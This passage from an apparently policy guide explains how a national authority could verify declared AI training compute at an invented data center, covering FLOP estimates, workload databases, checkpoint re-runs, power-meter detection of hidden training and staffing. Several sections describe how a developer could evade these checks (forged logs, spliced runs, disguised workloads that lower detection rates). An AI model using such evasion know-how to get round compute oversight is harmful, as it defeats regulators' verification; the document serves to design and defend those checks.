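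For the invented run, 6 × 200 billion × 10 trillion = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

The formula leaves out attention, the part of the calculation that relates each token to the others in the same text. Attention usually adds a few percent to the total when a large model trains on short passages. It can add far more if the passages are 100,000 tokens long, so the official should ask how long they are.

### Estimating from the machines

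FLOP = accelerators × peak speed × utilization × time

An H100's peak speed on 16-bit numbers is 989 teraFLOP per second (989 × 10^12). At 40% utilization, Tenant A's 16,000 accelerators perform a combined 6.3 × 10^18 FLOP per second, approximately. At that speed, 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP takes 1.9 million seconds, or about 22 days.

| Utilization (invented run) | Days on 16,000 H100s | Accelerator-hours explained | Left over from 34.6 million |
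|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 29 | 11.2 million | 23.3 million |
| 40% | 22 | 8.4 million | 26.1 million |
| 50% | 18 | 6.7 million | 27.8 million |

Utilization is the least certain input. Baker and colleagues give a range from below 1% to around 90% across all types of work, and say that training commonly achieves about 50%. Meta's largest Llama 3 model is a close comparison for the invented site because it trained on up to 16,384 H100s. In its 2024 paper, Meta reported utilization of 38% to 43%. The model had 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which comes to 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Meta also published a total of 30.84 million GPU-hours, which implies utilization of only about 35%, probably because the total includes restarts and other work around the main run.

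An official should not let the tenant supply both the running time and the utilization, since the tenant could then choose values that make the two estimates agree. The official can instead take the running time from the operator's reservation records and solve for utilization. If the records showed that the invented job occupied all 16,000 accelerators for 45 days, the utilization would be about 20%, half the expected level, and Tenant A would have to explain whether the software was inefficient or something else was running. If they showed eight days, the utilization would be 110%, which is impossible.

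The authority can also calculate utilization from the training log. At 40% utilization, the invented run would process about 5.3 million tokens per second. If the log shows 4 million, that implies utilization of about 30%.

### Where the estimates fail

Many recent models are sparse. They contain groups of parameters called experts and send each token to only a few of them, so the formula must use the number of active parameters. DeepSeek's technical report on its V3 model (2024) gives 671 billion total parameters, 37 billion active parameters for each token, and 14.8 trillion training tokens. The correct estimate is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. An official who used the total would get 6 × 10^25, about 18 times the correct figure.

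The estimate from the machines would expose this mistake. DeepSeek reported using 2.66 million GPU-hours for the main training stage. Its chips were a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, with the same peak speed on 16-bit numbers. In that time, they could have performed at most about 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP with 16-bit numbers, or twice as much with 8-bit numbers. Both limits are far below 6 × 10^25 FLOP.

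The number format matters because an H100 is about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. If Tenant A trained in 8-bit and achieved 40% of that higher peak, the hypothetical run would take 11 days instead of 22. Developers often mix formats within one run, so "40% utilization" means little unless the declaration states which format's peak it is measured against.

To save memory, a developer may discard intermediate results and recompute them during the backward pass, so the chips do more work than the model formula counts. Baker and colleagues distinguish model FLOP, which count each operation once, from hardware FLOP, which include the repeats. Suppose a developer declares 10^25 FLOP, but its chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. Both figures can be correct. Recomputing the whole forward pass raises the count from six operations per parameter to eight, which would explain a total of about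 1.33 × 10^25. The official still has to ask about the remaining 0.17 × 10^25, which may be work the developer repeated after crashes. An agreement that sets a limit has to state which total it applies to.

In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, a scoring system rates them, and the developer trains the model on the results. Producing answers is inference, which often runs at low utilization. If Tenant A's model generated 5 trillion tokens at 10% utilization, and the company then trained it on 1 trillion of them at 40%, this stage would add 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP, about a quarter of the main run, but would take 6.5 million accelerator-hours, more than three-quarters of the main run's total.

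Synthetic data, which other models generate for use in training, raises a similar problem. Those models may have generated it months earlier, at another site or on another company's machines. Extending compute accounting to such multi-stage work is still an open problem, according to the agenda of the *Workshop on Assurance and Verification of AI Development (AViD)*. The agenda also names reward models, which score answers in reinforcement learning, and distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's outputs.

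Abandoned runs may be missing from a declaration because they produced no finished model. If a developer trains for ten days on Tenant A's machines, finds a fault and starts again, the abandoned run has used 3.8 million accelerator-hours, but the developer can still truthfully say that it completed one run.

### Accounting for the other 26 million hours

At 40% utilization, the declared run leaves about 26 million accelerator-hours unaccounted for, enough for an undeclared run of 3.7 × 10^25 FLOP, three times the size of the declared one.

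A remainder of this size is not suspicious in itself. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, less than a third of it on serving customers. Most of the rest went to research and development, which includes much besides finished training runs. If Tenant A works similarly, it spends a lot of machine time on experiments that it never thought to declare.

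For compute accounting, the authority has to ask for all these uses. Scher and Thiergart describe the goal as showing that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation, so the authority doesn't have to explain every hour. If the rule covers runs above 10^25 FLOP, a secret run of that size would take about 5.6 million accelerator-hours at 50% utilization. Tenant A would then have to account for at least 20.5 million of the 26 million hours, and more if it could train in 8-bit. The authority should also carry the unexplained hours forward, because a developer could spread one run over several quarters.

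Baker and colleagues describe three versions of compute accounting, two of which depend on measurements such as power draw. The simplest needs only the formula above, turned around:

Accelerator-hours explained = declared FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per hour × assumed utilization)

If the authority assumes 30% utilization and Tenant A achieves 40%, the authority will attribute 11.2 million hours to a declared run that used only 8.4 million. Tenant A could then use the other 2.8 million hours in secret. Baker and colleagues therefore have the verifier assume a high utilization, so that the tenant bears the uncertainty.

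That protects against cheating but can harm an honest company. If Tenant A achieves 30% utilization and the authority assumes 50%, the run used 11.2 million hours but the authority's calculation accounts for only 6.7 million. The company would look as if it were hiding 4.5 million hours, when its software was just slow. Baker and colleagues suggest assuming the best utilization that developers achieve in practice, not a large overestimate. They also suggest that the verifier help operators become more efficient, perhaps with compensation.

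A small authority has legal power over the operator, so it can ask for the job's actual running time and speed. It can accept 30% for this run if the training log and the operator's records both support that figure. It then needs the high assumption only for hours without such evidence.

### Workload databases

Adding up thousands of jobs by hand would be hopeless, so the company needs a database that covers all its computing. In the version that Dean and Larsen propose, each entry records the hours, the type of accelerator and the time window. Other fields depend on the work:

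- Research jobs have an owner, code and datasets, with pointers to the AI agent that started the job and to any jobs it started in turn.
- Besides the model and token count, inference entries state whether the output later went into training. For internal use, they also list the research jobs that the model launched.
- Monitoring entries, for programs that watch for misuse, point to the work they were monitoring.

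An AI agent can start jobs without a person requesting each one, so officials need the pointers to trace a large unexplained job to a project and someone responsible for it. The field on training helps them identify jobs that generate synthetic data, which might otherwise appear in the accounts only as a service to customers.

The official first adds up the hours. For Tenant A's quarter, the entries should total 34.56 million, including idle time. Missing hours are easy to notice this way, but a company could label a secret training run "customer service" and the total would still be correct.

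If Dean and Larsen's 6% error under stronger auditing means 6% of all hours, Tenant A's share would be 2.1 million hours, enough for about 3 × 10^24 FLOP at 40% utilization. This would be a good result, since such a run is well below 10^25 FLOP. But the 6% is Dean and Larsen's own estimate, not a trial result, and in the blog version they say they are "not very confident in any given detail" of the proposal.

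One recommendation is to publish the results where misreporting has consequences, first in the safety frameworks that developers publish under California law and later in financial disclosures. A national authority could get a similar effect by having a senior manager sign the declaration under a law that penalizes false statements.

A database also covers only the machines connected to it. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, therefore wants auditors to look for hidden computing as well as false labels. At the invented site, Tenant A's database would omit the 800 undeclared accelerators even if all its entries were accurate. The import ledger helps auditors find such hidden hardware at a known site.

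Researchers are looking for stronger evidence than a company's own records. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes a way for an operator to prove that no undeclared work ran on its cluster, using evidence the operator could not tamper with. It doesn't try to determine whether the declared work was allowed. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a working draft on a related system, acknowledges that secret data centers could defeat that system and treats them as a separate problem.

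### Which records to sample

Officials can check a few of the largest jobs and a random selection of the rest. They should weight the random selection by accelerator-hours, because an unweighted one would mostly pick tiny jobs. Dean and Larsen suggest something similar for public reports, which would describe perhaps 30 projects that supposedly do not advance AI capabilities.

If false entries account for 10% of the hours, 30 draws have about a 96% chance of including at least one. If they account for 6%, the chance is 84%. Both figures hold only if the official recognizes a false entry on seeing it, so each claim needs a supporting record.

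| Claimed use | Records to request | What to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Completed run | Training log, dated checkpoints, the operator's storage records | Speed, dates and volumes of data |
| Abandoned run | Log up to the last hour, last checkpoint, the decision to stop | Whether a later job continued from that checkpoint |
| Experiments | Job log, version of the code, the researcher's notes | Whether many small jobs formed one large one |
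| Reinforcement learning | Tokens generated and tokens used for training | Hours for each stage |
| Serving customers | Token counts, invoices, bank receipts | Tokens against hours and income |
| Idle time | Maintenance tickets, the operator's status records | Dates and serial numbers |

Records from the operator are more useful than additional records from the tenant. A full checkpoint of a 200-billion-parameter model, including the extra values needed to resume training, takes up roughly 2 to 3 terabytes. If the operator provides the storage, it can see whether the tenant saved files of about that size at regular intervals, even if it can't read them.

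Real logs also show failures. Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training its largest Llama 3 model. At the same rate, Tenant A's 22-day run would have had about 170. A log of a run that size with no failures would need an explanation.

The authority can test the inference claim with simple arithmetic. Suppose Tenant A says it spent 10 million accelerator-hours serving customers with the 200-billion-parameter model. Assuming two operations per parameter for each token, it would have processed about 9 trillion tokens at 10% utilization and 18 trillion at 20%. Invoices for a few hundred billion tokens would fall far short of either total, although free users might explain part of the gap.

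These records can disappear quickly, and the authority may not want to hold confidential files. It can ask the tenant to send a hash of each log and checkpoint when the file is created. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and any later change to the file would produce a different code. Baker and colleagues suggest that a verifier choose a random sample from such hashes, so that the company needs to keep only the files in the sample. The official needs a secure computer and a calendar of deadlines, but doesn't need to know how to read a model.

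### Re-running part of a job

A log can show that the accelerators were busy, but a determined developer could falsify it. A verifier can test the training itself by re-running part of it. The developer supplies two neighbouring checkpoints and the code and data it used between them. The verifier then repeats the training from the earlier checkpoint and checks whether the result is close to the later one.

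Baker and colleagues divide the proof into two parts. Faithfulness means that the declared program produces the declared result. Uniqueness means that nobody could practically have produced the declaration without doing the declared work. The verifier can test faithfulness by re-running the training, but needs additional checks to rule out forged checkpoints or "training" code that copies in finished parameters. For example, the verifier can require the data to be in a random order that the developer did not choose, and test whether each checkpoint fits the data it was most recently trained on especially well.

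A developer could also join segments from different runs and present them as one. Random samples would probably miss the few places where the segments meet, so Baker and colleagues recommend checking every segment with tests that need little computing. They warn that researchers have done only limited testing of these defenses and that new attacks are possible.

A successful re-run doesn't prove that the run used all the hours the tenant claims. Baker and colleagues note that a developer can inflate the computing it declares by listing the same job twice or by adding useless calculations that it never ran to the declared code. The verifier has to look for near-duplicate jobs and check the code for work that has no effect. A re-run also doesn't show what happened on other machines.

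Exact agreement is hard to get because adding the same numbers in a different order can change the rounding, and accelerators don't always add in the same order. In some experiments these differences were small compared with the signs of cheating. Inference is easier to check. Baker and colleagues think an inspector could reproduce it exactly, but the developer would have to record the starting values of its random number generators, keep requests in their original groups, and use whole-number arithmetic with fixed rounding. The inspector could then repeat a random sample of customer requests.

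The computing itself is affordable. If Tenant A saved a checkpoint every 30 minutes, its 22-day run would have about 1,050 segments of 8,000 accelerator-hours each. Sixteen servers with eight H100s each could rerun one segment in about two and a half days. At the $2 per accelerator-hour assumed earlier, this would cost $16,000. If 10% of the segments were forged, the authority would have to rerun 29 randomly chosen segments to have a 95% chance of including a forged one, which would cost about $464,000.

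The main obstacle is access to the code and model. Scher and Thiergart call this a major downside of re-running segments of the training, since in some futures governments might guard such information as closely as the location of nuclear weapons. They suggest re-running the segments in a data center that all parties trust to keep the code and model secret, and whose only output would be whether the declaration was correct. A small authority is unlikely to build one, but the international inspectorate could run one for many countries. The national authority would then preserve the files, choose the segments at random and supervise their transfer.

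Until such a center exists, the tenant's engineers could repeat a segment of the run at the site, on servers that an inspector picks, while a specialist from the inspectorate watches. This is weaker evidence because the tenant controls the software and the operator controls the hardware, but it would still catch a company that had declared a run it could not reproduce. Inspectors could also read the code for the largest jobs, which needs no new technology but requires a very cooperative tenant or a strong law.

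### Legal thresholds and official counting rules

The main thresholds in EU and US state law differ by a factor of up to a thousand.

| Rule | Threshold in FLOP | Invented run (1.2 × 10^25) |
|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines: a general-purpose model | More than 10^23, plus the ability to generate text, speech, images or video | 120 times the threshold |
| EU AI Act: presumed systemic risk | More than 10^25 | 1.2 times the threshold |
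| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 | 12% of the threshold |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | More than 10^26 | 12% of the threshold |

Only the EU's 10^25 threshold works much like the declarations in this example. A company that offers its model in the EU must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. California's law mainly requires developers to publish information about their safety practices and report serious incidents. It doesn't make them declare each run to an inspector.

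Under the AI Act's recitals, a model's total includes the computing used for all work meant to improve it before release, such as pre-training (the main run on a large body of data), synthetic data generation and fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset). The recitals don't mention abandoned runs. California's total includes later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes. Officials therefore need a running total for each model as well as quarterly totals.

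The Commission's 2025 guidelines accept both estimates described above, from the model and from the machines, and allow an error of about 30%. A developer can therefore stay within the margin while reporting a run slightly above a threshold as below it. For example, Tenant A could report 9.3 × 10^24 FLOP for its run of 1.2 × 10^25.

The number format also affects whether a site can reach a threshold. To exceed 10^26 FLOP in one quarter on its 16,000 accelerators, Tenant A would need about 81% utilization in 16-bit, which is implausible for training. In 8-bit, which has a higher peak throughput, it would need only about 41%.

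Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang point out in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that enforcing these thresholds depends on self-reporting, because no technical method for verifying training is in place. They argue that cryptography could let a developer prove facts about a run without revealing its contents. For now, an authority that wants to test Tenant A's figure has to compare it with the operator's hours and the tenant's records.

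## Using electrical measurements to check declared use

Nearly all the records used so far come from the tenant or the operator. Electrical measurements could give the authority evidence of its own, because training draws power in a pattern that inference usually lacks. Four studies in 2026 tested whether an outsider could recognize training this way. The results are promising, but three of the studies measured only one to eight accelerators at a time, rather than a whole data center, and the fourth used simulated data.

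### Why training leaves a mark

A large training run repeats one cycle many thousands of times. In each cycle, every accelerator processes its share of the data and calculates how the model should change. The accelerators then exchange these results and update the model's parameters. None can begin the next cycle until the slowest has finished, so thousands of accelerators work and wait together.

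The chips' power draw rises and falls as they alternate between computing and communicating, in a cycle that often lasts about a second. Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, put the computing phase at 55–80% of each cycle, with lower power during communication. *EasyRider* (2026) reports an almost instant 80% drop for an H100. If Tenant A's 16,000 H100s, each rated at 700 watts, all dropped together, the load at the invented site would fall by about 9 MW and recover every second. *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (2026) describes the communication phase as a brief spike instead of a drop, but the rhythm is the same.

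The parameter update, which inference lacks, is a second electrical sign of training. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) expect the update's speed to depend more on memory than on arithmetic, making it electrically quieter than the rest of the training cycle. Inference also has no backward pass, so training uses about three times as much energy per token, according to Rahman and Tajdari (2026) in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*.

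Power also fluctuates during inference, but usually without a steady rhythm, because requests arrive at irregular times and the software keeps regrouping them. Vercellino and colleagues cite measurements from cloud data centers that are consistent with this. Training servers reached their peaks together and left only about 3% of power capacity spare, compared with about 21% for inference.

A billing meter can't detect the repeating power swings of AI training. A 15-minute reading averages about 900 one-second cycles into a single number, and steady power could produce the same reading. The authority needs a faster meter, and it also has to allow for slower cycles. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) cites measurements on large H100 jobs in which the swings repeated at intervals ranging from one second to tens of seconds.

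### Recognizing training on individual accelerators

Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cable of one Nvidia H200, a successor to the H100 with more memory. The probe senses the current's magnetic field, so it needs no access to the software. They made 930 ordinary five-second recordings at 10 million readings per second. The recordings covered 17 openly available models, each running inference and three kinds of training, and 25 other workloads, including an idle chip.

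They then trained a classifier, a program that sorts data into categories, on labelled recordings. It distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were not among its examples. Cutting the rate to about 39,000 readings per second made little difference, so simpler recording equipment may be enough.

The main limit is that these tests used only one accelerator. Every training recording also contained at least one complete parameter update. If a large run updated its model every ten seconds, about half of five-second recordings would contain no update, and the authority would have to record for longer.

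Rahman and Tajdari used readings from the chip itself. They recorded nine quantities reported by Nvidia's management software, including power, temperature and memory use, once a second during 1,404 runs on nine GPU models. Their classifier identified whether a chip was training with 98.2% accuracy, and it wrongly flagged 3.06% of the periods without training. It was also at least 99.4% accurate on undisguised work from types of chip it had not learned from, so an authority might not need sample recordings from every chip model in the country.

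This method needs no new sensors and doesn't slow the chips down. However, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) point out in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that anyone who controls the server can forge the readings. Rahman and Tajdari say a reliable system would need protected readings, a signed channel to the verifier, and monitoring software that nobody can replace.

Until those protections exist, the value of the readings depends on who runs the server. The reseller at the hypothetical site controls the software beneath its customers' virtual machines, so it could collect readings that the customers can't easily alter. If Tenant A rents whole servers, its own software would produce the readings, and the authority would be relying on the tenant's word again. The authority could partly check the readings by comparing the reported power with measurements from an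 outside meter. Rahman and Tajdari did this with a smart plug for 49 workloads on a desktop computer.

Both studies also tested training disguised as something else. Detection usually stayed above 90%, but in the hardest cases it fell to 48–88% for Gargiulo and Kulp and 43–87% for Rahman and Tajdari. An additional test raised Gargiulo and Kulp's figure to at least 98%. Rahman and Tajdari still detected at least 99.6% of disguised training that used several chips, which is the more relevant case for large models. These rates cover only the disguises the researchers tried, and a determined developer might find others.

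### Comparing power with recordings of declared work

A classifier of this kind needs examples of AI training runs. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested an alternative that needs only recordings of the work a tenant has declared. The software learns what that work looks like and flags anything different.

Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current on one H200. The declared activity was idle time and the two stages of inference, reading the prompt and generating the answer. The software flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second periods that contained hidden training, although it had not learned from any examples of training. When Kimpson ran it continuously over a day of separate recordings, it detected all 188 episodes of hidden training that he scored, typically within three seconds.

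An alarm from this system means that the chip is running something undeclared, which may or may not be training. When the chip did undeclared non-AI work, the software was in alarm 99.8% of the time. This suits an authority checking a declaration, but it requires the tenant to declare everything it runs. A company that serves dozens of models would need recordings of them all, and Kimpson did not test the method with that many. The only model he used had 168 million parameters, about a thousandth as many as Tenant A's.

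Kimpson also tried Gargiulo and Kulp's published classifiers on his own recordings. One labelled every recording of prompt reading, which is ordinary inference, as training. Another made that mistake only 2.4% of the time but completely missed the hidden training in one run. These errors occurred even though both laboratories used the same type of chip, so an authority shouldn't assume that a published accuracy figure will hold at its own site until it has tested the classifier there.

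### One meter for thousands of accelerators

Putting a probe on each of 20,000 accelerators would be a large project. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) asked whether a single meter on a building's power supply would be enough to distinguish training from inference. They simulated a data center in which one main job used 90% of the power that went to AI work and smaller training jobs used the rest. The software had to classify the main job as training or inference.

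Training cycles speed up and slow down, for instance when a chip overheats or the network is congested. The software therefore cuts each five-minute recording into overlapping 16-second pieces and measures how strongly the power varies at each frequency. It then looks for a strong frequency that changes only gradually from one piece to the next. A simpler test for a fixed frequency detected 98% of steady training but only 59% when the frequency drifted slightly. The software detected at least 96% at every amount of drift tested, with a false-alarm rate of 1% per five-minute window.

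The meter must take at least two readings per second, and each reading must average over half a second or less. Detection fell to 33% with one reading per second, and to 32% when the meter read quickly but averaged over a full second. If a cycle lasts one second, a one-second average contains exactly one cycle, so every reading is about the same. Some meters also filter out fast variations before taking a reading, and these would need about 3.4 readings per second. An official who buys a meter therefore has to check its averaging time and filter as well as its reading rate.

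All these results come from a model of a data center, because real measurements at that scale are mostly proprietary. The training part of the model relies on published measurements and assumes that power falls by about 30% during communication, a more cautious figure than *EasyRider*'s 80%. The researchers developed the inference part themselves, and it has not been compared with real recordings.

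The simulated cycles lasted between two-thirds of a second and two seconds, but some real runs have longer cycles. If we assume that each cycle of the invented run covered 16 million tokens, a cycle would last about three seconds at the run's speed of 5.3 million tokens per second. The software can search for slower rhythms, but it then has to analyze longer pieces of the recording.

A meter is much less useful for estimating how much computing took place. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that, in tests on Nvidia A100 chips, the most hidden work that power readings alone could fail to rule out was between 41% and 116% of the machine's declared capacity. Re-running the declared work could reduce this to about 34%, but only if the verifier also knew the chip's clock speed, which nobody can yet check reliably from outside. The authority therefore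 still needs compute accounting.

Tenant A openly trains models, so the length of the training could be more informative than its presence. The declared run should take about 22 days. If a strong electrical rhythm lasted 60 days, the authority would have a reason to ask for more job logs. The extra days might be legitimate experiments, since the method can't tell which run a rhythm belongs to or how large the run is.

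Officials could also compare the meter readings with the training log. A run of this size would probably stop and restart many times because of hardware failures, and each stop in the log should match a pause in the rhythm of the readings. A tenant that invented its log afterwards would have to get all those times right.

### How many false alarms to expect

A false-alarm rate means little until someone multiplies it by the number of meters and the number of tests. A day has 288 five-minute windows, so a 1% rate gives about three false alarms a day per meter. The other rates look like this if they hold at the invented site:

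| Monitoring (invented site) | Rate in the study | False alarms at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| One supply meter, each five-minute window on its own | 1% per window (Kimpson and colleagues) | About 3 a day |
| One supply meter, a whole day judged together | 0.1% per day (Kimpson and colleagues) | About 1 in 3 years |
| On-chip readings from the reseller's 3,000 accelerators | 3.06% per 30-second window (Rahman and Tajdari) | About 92 every half-minute |
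| Separate probes on 20,000 accelerators | One alarm in 8.8 hours on one GPU (Kimpson) | About 2,300 an hour |

Three alarms a day from one meter are manageable. Three meters would produce nine alarms a day, and at half an hour of work each, these would take about four and a half hours, more than half of one official's time.

A single alarm is weak evidence of training. If false alarms are independent, a meter has about a 94% chance of producing at least one on a day without any training. Judging many windows together gives stronger evidence. At a 96% detection rate, a full day of training would trigger alarms in about 276 of the 288 windows, compared with about three on a day without training.

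Kimpson and colleagues tested a formal version of this idea. It raised three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days without a main training run. Disguise reduced detection here as well, but even the most effective disguise they tested went undetected in only 13% of day-long runs. In a small experiment, that disguise also required 93% more computing to train a model to the same standard.

False alarms in practice may not be independent. A batch job that runs every night could trigger the same alarm each time, and the counts from a simulation would then be too optimistic.

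The figure of 2,300 alarms an hour is very uncertain because it rests on a single alarm in 8.8 hours of recordings. By the usual statistical method, that result is compatible with anything from about 60 to 13,000 an hour across 20,000 accelerators. The recordings were also unrepresentative, because the chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours and ran inference for only 0.475. The one alarm came while the chip was idle. There were no alarms during inference, but such a short recording only suggests a rate below 6.3 an hour per accelerator, or 126,000 an hour for the site.

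Longer tests would show whether the false-alarm rate is low enough. As a rule of thumb, if a monitor runs for T hours without a false alarm, the authority can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/T per hour. Suppose the authority could handle one false alarm a day from all 20,000 accelerators. To show that the rate was this low, it would need 1.44 million accelerator-hours without a false alarm. This would take three days with probes on every accelerator, or 600 days with probes on 100 of them.

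Rahman and Tajdari's software has an adjustable threshold. The authority could set the threshold to produce fewer alarms, but the software would then miss more AI training. The manufacturer or a researcher can explain this trade-off, but the authority has to choose the setting because it has to investigate the alarms.

### What the staff must understand

A meter on the site's main supply measures everyone's combined power use. At the invented site, Tenant A's declared training could hide a smaller run by one of the reseller's customers, so each large tenant needs a meter on its own supply. The single-line diagram shows where these supplies separate. If two tenants' racks share a circuit, the operator may have to rewire them. Otherwise, the authority has to accept a combined reading.

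The authority should also place the meter between the accelerators and any equipment that smooths their power draw. Some data centers may install such equipment because large swings in power draw can damage the grid, and a meter on the grid side of it would record only gradual changes. The *EasyRider* prototype, for example, spreads a rack's sudden changes over 30 seconds or more. It does this in the rack's own power supply, so the meter would have to be inside the rack.

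The H200 in the two laboratory studies was a plug-in card with its own power cable, to which a probe could be clamped. Servers with eight H100s usually draw power through a shared circuit board, so the chips have no separate cables to clamp. Measuring individual chips in these servers would require finding another place for the probe and repeating the tests there. Kimpson did not try using one probe for several chips.

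Operators may worry that electrical measurements will expose their secrets. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research in which attackers used physical signals to recover a model's design and parameters, and users' text. A meter that takes a few readings per second should reveal far less than a probe that takes thousands, so the authority should choose the slowest sensor that can still check the declared use. It can also keep the raw recordings on site and take away only the alarms.

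Kimpson's method needs a reference recording made while an official knows exactly what is running. If any training runs during the recording, by accident or otherwise, the software can come to treat training as normal. The official should agree a list of workloads with the tenant in advance, then write down the times while watching the tenant's engineer start each one.

The list of declared uses has to be complete. Kimpson's software uses one set of recordings to learn what declared work looks like and another to set how unusual the power must be to trigger an alarm. When both sets contained only recordings of the chip generating answers, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the chip's idle time. Those alarms would be a nuisance, but everyone would notice them. Adding idle time to the second set only raised the alarm threshold so high that the monitor missed all 188 episodes of hidden training.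 It also raised no alarms on declared work, so nothing showed that it had stopped working.

The official should also record reference measurements on several days. A reference from about four minutes of a single session wrongly flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days, compared with 11% of the rest of that session. The official should repeat the recordings when the tenant adds a model or the operator changes the power equipment.

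A broken monitor can fail to flag training without showing any sign of a fault, so staff must test it with training that they know is taking place. Kimpson's working monitor flagged all such training, while the broken one flagged only 0.17%. The official could ask a tenant to run an agreed training job for an hour and check that the monitor flags it.

The authority can use Tenant A's declared run to test the supply meter. If the software detects no rhythm during those 22 days, either the equipment has failed or the run didn't happen as declared. Passing this test doesn't guarantee that the system will detect every kind of training. Kimpson found that a monitor could flag ordinary training and still miss training that looked more like the declared work, so some tests should use harder examples.

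**Alarm follow-up.** Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which starts an investigation but doesn't prove a violation. Several harmless things could cause one. Kimpson and colleagues mention customer requests that arrive at regular intervals, large batches of inference, and a control circuit in the A100 that produces its own rhythm. They suggest keeping a list of such causes for each facility. The official could then work through an alarm in this order:

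1. Check that the meter and its clock are working, and whether other meters recorded the same pattern.
2. Compare the pattern with the list of known causes at the site.
3. Ask the operator about maintenance, restarts and changes to the power equipment at that time.
4. Ask the tenant for the job log for those minutes and compare it with the declaration.
5. If the alarm remains unexplained, save the recording and ask the inspectorate for help.

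The official should not automatically close every case that matches a known cause, because power use during training can follow a similar rhythm. If the same explanation keeps coming up, the official should occasionally ask for the job log anyway. The meter, the operator's records and the tenant's logs need synchronized clocks, or no one can tell which job was running when the alarm began.

### What to leave to specialists

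A national official can learn to supervise recordings, run the agreed tests and investigate most alarms. A qualified electrician has to install the meters, and an instrument engineer should choose them and check their averaging time, filters and accuracy. Someone with experience in physical security also has to protect the sensors and cables against tampering.

People who understand signal processing, statistics and AI workloads would have to adapt the detection software to the site's chips, set the alarm level from local recordings, and work out the false-alarm rate. They would also have to test the software against new ways of disguising workloads, preferably in a laboratory that keeps the results confidential. Few small authorities could justify employing this team for one or two sites, but the international inspectorate could employ one for all its members.

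Kimpson and colleagues plan next to measure real training on many accelerators with an external meter, but they don't yet have the equipment. Meanwhile, national staff can practise on the public recordings by Vercellino and colleagues, who measured H100s every tenth of a second during training, fine-tuning and inference. Staff can quickly learn what a slow meter misses by averaging a training recording over one second, and then over 15 minutes.

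## The staff required and how scarce they are

All the checks on the hypothetical data center would take about 200 working days a year, roughly one full-time job, but they require five kinds of expertise. Much of the time goes to reading invoices, contracts and customs forms, and every government employs people who can do that. A few weeks of the work require a machine-learning engineer, whom even rich governments struggle to hire.

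### Five roles

| Role | Minimum competence | Where to look | Days a year (invented site) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power and cooling engineer | Follow a single-line diagram, identify spare equipment, turn meter data into an estimate of IT power | Grid company, energy ministry, public works department | 16 |
| Customs and records auditor | Keep a ledger by serial number, trace company owners, draw a random sample | Customs, tax office, national audit office, bank investigators | 64 |
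| Cloud systems engineer | Read job logs and reservation records, identify accelerators with the manufacturer's software, know who could have edited a log | Telecom company, bank, government data center, university computing center | 48 |
| Machine-learning engineer | Estimate the size of a training run, judge its log and utilization, read training code | AI company, university research group | 24 |
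| Lead | Understand how uncertain each estimate is, use the authority's legal powers, decide what goes to the inspectorate | Senior inspector from a nuclear, financial or environmental regulator | 46 |

The first role covers electrical engineering and cooling. An electrical engineer can do the routine work and call in a cooling specialist when the site expands. The table leaves out the signal-processing specialists who would adapt power-monitoring software to the site, because the inspectorate should employ them.

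The two computing roles, cloud systems engineer and machine-learning engineer, are easy to confuse. A cloud systems engineer knows how a cluster reserves, runs and records jobs, but not necessarily what a job was for. Suppose the operator's records show that Tenant A's declared run took 45 days instead of the expected 22, and Tenant A says its software was inefficient. The cloud engineer can check whether the records are genuine, but the authority needs a machine-learning engineer to judge the explanation.

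The lead has to withstand pressure, since the operator may be one of the country's largest foreign investors. A written rule for referring cases to the inspectorate would help. For example, it could require the lead to refer any gap that is still unexplained after 30 days and would break a limit if it lasted a year.

The rule should cover the computing that undeclared accelerators could do over the next year. At 50% utilization, the 800 at the invented site could perform about 3 × 10^24 FLOP in a quarter, less than a third of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A lead who assessed each quarter separately might therefore close the case every time, even though the accelerators would reach the threshold after about 290 days.

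### A year's work at the invented site

The figures below are estimates for this example, in eight-hour days. They cover an ordinary year, after the authority has built its ledger and installed a meter on Tenant A's power supply.

| Task | Assumptions | Person-days |
|---|---|---|
| Power and cooling | Half a day a month on meter data, four days a year on drawings and equipment lists, one two-day visit | Power engineer 12 |
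| Import ledger | Two days a month, including requests for missing documents | Auditor 24 |
| Server counts | Four visits by two people, two days each with travel and the report | Auditor 8, cloud engineer 8 |
| Users | One day to trace the owners of each of eight large users, then three days per person each quarter to update customer lists and compare hours | Auditor 20, cloud engineer 12 |
| Training declarations | 30 sampled jobs a quarter at two hours each, plus two and a half days on the totals | Cloud engineer 20, machine-learning engineer 20 |
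| Supply meter | Four days a quarter for tests, reference recordings and a few alarms | Power engineer 4, cloud engineer 8, machine-learning engineer 4 |
| Filing and secure storage | One day a month | Auditor 12 |
| Decisions, letters and reports | One day a week for 46 weeks | Lead 46 |
| **Total** | | **198** |

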